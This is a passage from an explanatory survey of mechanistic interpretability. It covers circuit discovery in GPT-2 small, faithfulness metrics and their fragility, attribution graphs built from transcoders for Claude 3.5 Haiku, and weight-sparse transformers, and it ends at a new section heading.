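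2. Run the original sentence again with the sender set to its value from the altered sentence and every other head held at its original value. The MLPs recompute. Record what the receiver would have taken in.
3. Run the original sentence a last time, changing only what the receiver takes in, and measure the logit difference.

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. They found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that had a strong, helpful direct effect on the output. Next they made the query vectors of those heads the receiver, found four heads that influenced those vectors, and continued towards the input. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The table lists the classes roughly in the order they act, using the sentence about Mary and John as the example.

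| Class | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first "John", which yields much the same signal |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, read that signal and change the Name Movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" |
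| Name Mover | 3 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Move names to the output when the Name Movers are ablated |

The Negative Name Movers, which push the network's output away from the right answer, were unexpected. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the network's predictions less confident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

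Much of the evidence for these jobs comes from tests other than ablation. To check that Name Movers copy, Wang and colleagues took the stream vector at a name's position and multiplied it by the matrices that determine what the head writes. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also ran the network on random tokens and found that the two Previous Token heads attended to the preceding token more than any other heads did.

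The S-Inhibition heads carry two signals about "John": where the name first appeared and which name it was. Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences with one or both signals reversed, and found that the logit difference is roughly 2.31*P* + 0.99*T*. *P* is 1 when the position signal is the original and −1 when it is reversed. *T* is 1 or −1 in the same way for the name itself, and 0 when the name is a random one. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name does. With both signals reversed, the logit difference favored "John" almost as strongly as it had originally favored "Mary".

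If the network finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting a sentence that doesn't change the right answer, such as "Mary had a good day", in the middle. The wrong name then scored higher than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

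The circuit's largest gap is that it contains no MLPs. The researchers left them out because only attention moves information between positions and the task seemed to be mainly about moving information. But when they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the network gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLPs whose role nobody has explained.

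### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. *F*(*M*) is the average logit difference of the full model *M*, and *F*(*C*) is the same average for the circuit *C*, with everything outside *C* ablated.

Faithfulness means that *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*). For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the full model's 3.56. Later researchers mostly use a normalised score, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, write as

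f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here *m* is the chosen measure of performance, such as the logit difference, *N* is the full network, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. Suppose the full network scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 1. The plain ratio is 3/4, or 75%, but the normalised score is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 67%. Normalising matters because the plain ratio would give even the empty circuit 25%. A normalised score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network. The score can exceed 1, for example when a circuit leaves out components like the Negative Name Movers.

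Completeness is a guard against redundancy. Imagine a network with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to give the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. The omission comes to light if the researcher removes that sub-circuit from the full network, which goes on working, and from the proposed circuit, which now contains nothing. A circuit *C* is therefore complete if, for every subset *K* of its members, removing *K* leaves the circuit and the full network with similar performance:

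|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every K ⊆ C

Minimality excludes passengers. For every member *v*, there must be some set *K* of other members such that, once *K* is gone, removing *v* as well makes a real difference:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large for some K

All 26 heads passed, though some only just. Once one of the Previous Token heads was gone, removing the other lowered the logit difference from 2.28 to 1.31. For one Backup Name Mover, the best set of other heads to remove first gave a change from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop equal to about 1% of the full model's score. The test is lenient because a head has to matter only in the most favourable setting found.

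Completeness was harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Removing random subsets, or one class of heads at a time, produced small discrepancies between the circuit and the full network. They then used a greedy search, adding heads to *K* one by one to make the discrepancy as large as possible, and found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from different classes, and nobody could say what they had in common. The circuit was therefore incomplete by the paper's own standard, and Wang and colleagues could not tell what was missing.

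They also built a naive circuit of 13 heads, without the Backup and Negative Name Movers and with fewer Induction and Duplicate Token heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so someone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the naive circuit. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Movers when they ablated all three Name Movers at once to check that they had missed no copies. They expected the network to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had barely influenced the output before now supplied the name. The Negative Name Movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them began to increase it. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

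A researcher who relied on this ablation would have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter. The spare circuits that Sejnowski mentioned cause the same difficulty in brains, but in a network researchers can watch the replacement happen. Path patching also avoids part of the problem, because it holds all other heads at their original values while measuring one head's direct effect, so they cannot compensate.

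The cause is unknown. Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step and so trains it to work without them, but they did not test this. It is also unclear whether "backup" describes these heads' function. The researchers chose the eight heads with the largest effects above an arbitrary threshold of 2%. Four of them behaved much like Name Movers, but others copied "John" as readily as "Mary". On random text that repeats itself, most of the Name Movers and Backup Name Movers helped to predict the next token, so they seem to have ordinary functions outside this task.

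This makes the three tests harder to interpret. A complete circuit must include the heads that take over when others are disabled, so nearly a third of the 26 heads are included mainly for what they do after researchers have damaged the network. The complete circuit is useful to someone who wants to disable a behaviour and needs to know every route to it. The smaller circuit fails the completeness test, but it may better describe the main route by which the intact network finds "Mary".

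### Automated discovery

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, and other researchers did the same for a few other tasks. Conmy and colleagues noticed that all these researchers followed the same procedure. They chose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success, decided how finely to divide the network, and then patched repeatedly to remove whatever was unnecessary. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the patching.

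The circuit-finding algorithm ACDC starts with the complete graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time, replacing each edge's value with the one it would have on an altered prompt. It then measures how much further this moves the network's predictions from the original ones, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

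One test required GPT-2 small to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC selected 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already identified all of them by hand. This agreement suggests that the automation works, but it does not show that the circuit is right, because the earlier researchers had also used patching, and a mistake that comes from patching itself could appear in both results.

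ACDC is also greedy, and redundancy can make its results misleading. In the network with two identical sub-circuits, removing an edge from one doesn't hurt performance, so ACDC discards that edge. The other sub-circuit then becomes essential and stays. The search order determines which one survives. Conmy and colleagues report that the order affected the outcome in one experiment, and that the method is sensitive to the choice of altered prompts and fails at some settings.

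It is slow as well, since it needs a separate run for every edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. As Barez and colleagues write it, the score of an edge is

s ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_clean − h_corrupt)

where *h* is the activation that travels along the edge and *M* is the measure of performance. The gradient ∂M/∂h gives the rate at which performance changes with a tiny change in *h*, and the formula assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to the altered value. Two forward runs and one backward run supply everything it needs.

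In the toy network from earlier, with output 3*a* + *b*, the rate is constant. The gradient for *a* is 3 and the activations differ by 2, so the score is 6, which is exactly how much the output falls when *a* is patched. Now suppose that any part of *a* above 1 has no effect on the output. At the original value, *a* = 2, the gradient is then 0 and so is the score, but patching *a* to 0 still lowers the output by 3. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient along the way from the altered value to the original. Here the gradient is 3 for half the distance and 0 for the other half, which averages to 1.5, and 1.5 × 2 gives the correct answer of 3. In practice, researchers approximate the average by computing the gradient at a handful of points along the way.

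### What the benchmark measures

By 2025 there were many discovery methods, and most inventors had evaluated theirs in their own way. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare the methods on the same tasks: the indirect-object task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. They used GPT-2 small and three larger models with up to eight billion weights. They fixed the altered version of each prompt in advance and kept one test set private, with names that do not occur in the public data.

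They avoid deciding how large a circuit should be. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and the benchmark plots faithfulness *f* against the proportion *k* of edges kept. It derives two scores from this curve:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high when circuits do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero when circuits of every size behave just like the full network on the task. Only CMD bears on whether a circuit explains the network. Doing the task well and matching the network are conflicting goals, which earlier work often confused. A circuit without the Negative Name Movers, for example, may do the task better than the network and therefore describe the network less well.

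The table gives a selection of CMD scores, where lower is better. Edge patching is the exact calculation that attribution patching approximates.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow to run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
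| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Good methods do far better than random selection, so their importance scores contain real information. Circuits of selected edges also fit much better than circuits of whole components, because keeping a component means keeping all its connections, which quickly uses up the allowed number of edges. On the hard science questions, even the best circuits don't match the full network closely, so the near-perfect scores for indirect objects are a poor guide to results on richer tasks.

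The exact calculation does surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues point out that they could run it on only a few examples. They also suggest that because edge patching, like attribution patching, tests each edge separately, its scores may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once. If two routes are redundant, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both would score zero. However, a method that considers many edges together did not perform best either.

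They also trained a model to perform the indirect-object task using a circuit they had chosen, so the correct circuit was known. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81, attribution patching 0.73 and exact edge patching 0.28. A method can therefore score almost perfectly on faithfulness in GPT-2 small and still do worse than guessing at finding a known circuit.

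A competition later that year brought moderate improvements. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that averaged the scores of several methods and raised the best CPR for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small from 2.30 to 2.43. A CPR of 1 would match the network, so these circuits favour the right name far more strongly than the network does. Another team noticed that some edges help on certain prompts and harm on others, so it resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign. It also changed how it chose among the remaining edges. On the indirect-object task, its circuits had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5, slightly better than or equal to the best earlier results. On the multiple-choice questions, its CMD for Llama-3.1 was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 from plain attribution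 patching.

### Does a faithful circuit reveal the mechanism?

The score for how well a circuit reproduces a network's behaviour depends on the test procedure as well as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* by retesting published circuits with small changes to the procedure. A high score for a circuit with 1% of the network's edges therefore does not prove that the network uses that circuit to produce the behaviour, although the comparison with random edges provides some evidence that it does.

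A researcher testing a circuit has to decide what the units are, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, which replacement values to use, and at which token positions to use them. They must also decide whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in an altered one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

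The indirect-object circuit had scored 87% when its discoverers ablated whole heads using mean values and distinguished between token positions. Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which arguably better suits a circuit defined by its edges, and the median score rose to well over 100%. Scores fell when they used values from single altered sentences or ablated at every token position, and some combinations scored below 0%. Scores also rose with the number of sentences in the reference average.

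The score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences across prompts before comparing the circuit with the network, or score each prompt first and then average the scores. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 against 2.25, a score of 89%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The original researchers averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they scored each prompt first. Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can match the network on average but on few individual prompts, because it overshoots on some and falls short on others.

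Some of this sensitivity is harmless. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports at each position the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One edge carries only the positions of the characters. These are the same for every input, so patching in values from another input changes nothing, while zeroing removes the information. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer but searched for it by patching, so their methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used patching both to define the circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

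They conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation if they want to know how the network chooses between names. This justifies the choice of replacement value, as it did for *b* in the toy network, but not the other choices in the method. Averaging first and averaging last don't help answer different questions about the network, so a claim that holds with only one of them is about how the results were calculated.

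Even if everyone agreed on a procedure, faithfulness would test only the circuit's output. Two different circuits for the same task can both score well. A circuit's components may also reach the right answer differently from how the researcher explains it, since the score doesn't depend on the explanation. If someone swapped the labels "Duplicate Token" and "Name Mover", the faithfulness of the 26 heads would still be 87%. The claim that some heads detect duplicates and others copy names is based on the attention patterns, the copying experiment, the reversed signals and the confusing sentences.

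### Stricter tests

Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim, so that researchers who describe edges ablate edges, and looking at the worst cases as well as the average. Barez and colleagues would also have researchers check that a circuit is necessary as well as sufficient, compare it with random sets of the same size, measure how removing it affects other behaviours, and repeat the search with paraphrased prompts and different settings. They expect few circuits to pass every test. In their reading of the literature, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

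These measurements do not test the explanation itself. Causal scrubbing, a method from the non-profit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, tests whether each component does the job that researchers assign to it. If they claim that a component only detects whether a number is even, swapping in its activation from a different even number should leave the output unchanged. The strictest version makes such swaps along every path from input to output. It is often impossible to carry out because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

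In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) set stricter requirements, treating an explanation as a program in which each step corresponds to a block of the network. For every block, researchers must supply one function that translates its activations into the program's symbols and another that translates the symbols back. They can then check whether each step gives the same result as its block, and whether the network's answer stays the same when the step replaces the block.

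They also require both checks for the first two steps together, the first three, and so on, because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is free of error only about 60% of the time. An earlier and much-admired explanation of how a small transformer does modular addition included evidence about the individual steps but none about the whole chain.

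Palumbo and colleagues applied their conditions to that network and to one they had trained to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. The second network's first block breaks the formula into clauses, and its second block tries out the possible assignments of true and false. Both explanations satisfied the conditions to a good approximation. The check only involves counting disagreements on test inputs, but researchers first need a complete program for the network and a translation for every step. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they would have to start with the MLPs.

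## Circuits built from learned features

Nobody has explained the MLPs in the indirect-object circuit, partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, as many attention heads do. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore build circuits from features that a second network learns to extract from the network being studied.

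### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, it has to spread each feature over several neurons and let features share them. Suppose a layer's activation consists of only two numbers, and the network needs three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

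To read off a feature, a later layer multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds up the results. When only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If the later layer treats negative readings as zero, it recovers A exactly. When A and B are both present, each reads 0.5, so the layer detects the right two features but underestimates their strength. When all three are present, the vectors cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

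The first of the two numbers changes whenever any of the three features appears. A researcher who ablated that number would damage all three features and might conclude that they belonged together, even though they share only the place where they are stored.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the vector from that list. Training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many features at a time. Many of the features correspond to things people can name, such as a place or a topic. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

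Sparse autoencoders describe what a layer represents, but not how the layer computed it. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output by way of rarely active features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. It works in three steps:

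1. At layer ℓ, multiply the stream vector x_ℓ by a learned matrix E_ℓ, which gives every feature a score.
2. Set each score that falls below a threshold to zero. The remaining scores are the feature activations, a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ).
3. Rebuild the MLP's output by adding up what the active features of this layer and all earlier layers write to it, ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ, where the D matrices are also learned.

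Training makes the following total as small as possible:

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

The first part is the error in rebuilding the true MLP outputs y_ℓ. The second is a penalty for each active feature *i*, where d_i stands for everything the feature writes. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature adds little more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, so the penalty mostly counts how many features are active. The researchers choose the constants λ and *c* and the number of features in the transcoder.

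Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The research model's largest transcoder had an average of 88 active features per token and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's largest transcoder averaged 235 active features per token, with an average error of about 21.7%.

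### Attribution graphs

A replacement model is a network whose MLPs have been swapped for the transcoder, with the attention heads left in place. The largest one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones, where it was at least 80% confident. The replacement model's errors add up from one layer to the next.

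To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model. They add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation of their own. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected model's output then matches the original exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are the right parts, because adding back the errors would produce the same match even with a very bad transcoder.

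Freezing the attention patterns makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The strength of the edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of *s* and w_{s→t} is a fixed weight for this prompt. If one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, and another has an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.5, they contribute 3 and −2 to the score of *t*. The features, error nodes, input tokens and possible outputs, together with these edges, make up the prompt's attribution graph.

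However, the graph shows what information the heads moved but not why they moved it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show how the network found the word that had followed "Aunt" before. A graph of this kind would also miss the contribution of the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which work by changing where other heads attend.

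Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They score each node by its influence on the output along all paths, then keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes. For one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, a looser one left 236, and a stricter one left 27.

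Finally, they group the remaining features by hand into supernodes, which are the boxes in the published diagrams. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but all that matters here is that the word starts with a D, so the researchers treat the features as one unit. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

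### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised a connection between the two cities. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". But the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route seems to operate alongside a shortcut.

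The graph describes the replacement model, so after fixing their labels and groups, the researchers intervened on the original network. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the network named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features made the features for saying a capital less active but hardly changed the Texas features. When the researchers inhibited the features for saying a capital, the network gave answers that weren't capitals.

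This resembles a double dissociation, with features in place of tasks, but part of the result was almost guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that when attention is frozen, an intervention nearly always confirms the graph's direct connections, because both use the same fixed weights. The real tests are the indirect effects and the network's output. Inhibition is also stronger than ablation, since it sets features to a negative multiple of their original values. The researchers often had to do this to change the output at all. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism, but negative values may also give later layers a misleading signal, like the spoofing that Li and Janson found.

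A swap provides better evidence for the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the network output "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer. Similar swaps worked with places that were not US states, though some required stronger activation. These results are strong evidence that the network can use a representation of the state to find the capital. They do not measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much came through the shortcut.

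Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The examples therefore show that such intermediate steps can occur, but not how common they are.

### What the method contributes to the diagram

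Texas may be a real intermediate step even if the box labelled "Texas" is partly the researchers' creation. The boxes depend partly on the dictionary size, which is the number of features in the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word comes next. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases from a general one. For example, a general feature for US cities can end up excluding New York and Los Angeles.

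Choosing a smaller dictionary to avoid splitting makes the reconstruction of the activations less accurate, and nothing in the procedure identifies one size as the right one for the network. The concept of saying "during" might be one part at one dictionary size and twelve at another, and researchers who group the twelve by hand are choosing the level of detail themselves.

The groups can also contain unexpected features. A supernode for Michael Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues labelled some features from examples of ordinary text, and mistook a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one for sums ending in 5. They found the error when they studied two-digit addition, where they could test every feature on all 10,000 possible problems, a complete check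 that few other subjects allow.

The same study provides better support for some of the groupings. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left the size paths mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. Inhibiting the features for approximate size had the reverse effect on the paths. Such a clear separation would be surprising if the grouping were arbitrary.

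Reconstruction errors also distort the diagram. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace how the model came to refuse. They also tested the connections between features on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in each graph and measuring the effect on downstream features. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and the effect of ablation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

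That test covered individual connections. To compare the two models as a whole, the researchers made the same change in the original network and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Agreement got much worse over further layers, and larger dictionaries seemed to do slightly worse. An attribution graph is therefore more trustworthy about immediate effects than about long chains of effects.

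The type of transcoder affects the length of those chains. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained separately on each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in layer 1. This makes the diagram easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in the per-layer version, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If these features also reinforce each other in the original network, the simpler diagram misrepresents the mechanism.

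*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes with true and false values by a known mechanism. The transcoder could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that behaved the same. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this, presumably because they penalize intermediate features, which a direct connection doesn't need. Evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but in some cases cross-layer and per-layer transcoders yield sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

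In the Dallas example, this bias casts more doubt on the shortcut than on the intermediate step. A transcoder biased towards direct connections might produce a false link from Dallas to Austin, but it would be less likely to produce a false Texas step. The Sacramento answer is independent evidence for the Texas step, but the interventions reported for this example do not test the shortcut on its own.

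Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method, in work that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues present on Neuronpedia. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenge the need for learned features. They report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and trace circuits directly through neurons. Using neurons would remove the transcoder's errors and the need to choose a dictionary size, but it would not make each neuron easy to label, and researchers would still have to decide which neurons to group together.

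### Training a network to have small circuits

A learned feature can be active on few inputs and still be connected to almost every other feature. Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between features that were never active together, so these weights had no apparent effect on the network's behaviour. Researchers call them interference weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* avoids them by training a network in which most weights are exactly zero. As *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains, this guarantees that the components have few connections, but training the network takes a great deal of compute.

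Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) of OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest networks. They also limited activations so that about a quarter of the values at each node location were nonzero.

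They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task to a fixed standard. Each node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel within a head, or a single point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, all much smaller units than a head. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. At the same level of task performance, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense network that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely harmed performance.

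The smallest example, a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Even in a circuit this small, the components may also be used for other tasks, so the circuit is not necessarily a module.

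Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head uses a threshold on that average to detect a nested list. Since a longer list dilutes the average, Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would leave out a bracket when a nested list was very long. Both that network and dense networks of similar ability made this error. This is an impressive test of the explanation because few people would expect a list's length to matter without knowing about the averaging.

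Weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of similar ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the network less capable. Making the network larger improves this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think weight-sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

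To apply the method to an existing dense network, the researchers trained a sparse network alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense network, which then became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridges show that the two networks represent some of the same information and that it can be translated between them, but not that the dense network uses the same circuit. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

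### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeats the main experiments on networks trained on simple stories. The results mostly confirm that weight-sparse networks have smaller circuits. But the pruning method could also find circuits for behaviour that the network did not have.

One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a name and an action, as in a phrase beginning "when Rita". About 10 nodes were enough. The researcher then replaced the correct answers with nonsense, "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, and pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. Pruning had also changed the roles of some nodes in the circuits for sensible tasks. For example, one node distinguished questions from statements in a pruned network but not in the original.

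In another test, each sentence named two people of opposite sexes, and the right pronoun referred to the first. A circuit can get this right by identifying the sex of the first person, or by identifying the second person's and choosing the opposite pronoun. Sentences about two people of the same sex distinguish the two methods, because only the first method works on them. The full network was right on 81% of these sentences. The researcher pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit that met the standard on the original task. Many of those circuits failed almost completely on the same-sex sentences, so they were using the second method even though the full network must have been using the first.

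One commenter on the post, who works on parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into parts, suggested why this happens. A search that can ablate any combination of nodes in a large network may find important nodes whose removals cancel each other out. The commenter recommended testing circuits with randomly or adversarially chosen sets of ablations instead of ablating everything outside the circuit. The replication also set ablated nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, and its author concedes that averages might have produced more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to pruning and does not settle whether sparse training makes a network easier to understand.

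Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this without choosing a task or extracting a circuit. They removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules, as Python functions, for when the weight should matter. Restoring the weight only where a rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions and keep working on ten new samples of text.

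| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The two networks trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and even in the sparse networks most nonzero weights had no reliable rule. In the dense networks almost no weights had one, so researchers cannot expect to explain an ordinary language model by reading its weights one by one.

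## When several circuits or algorithms pass the same tests

Many of the pruned circuits that picked the right pronoun used a method that the full network could not have used. Researchers discovered this with sentences about two people of the same sex. But researchers can reject an explanation only if it fails one of their tests, and sometimes several incompatible explanations pass them all.

### Two ways to compute one function

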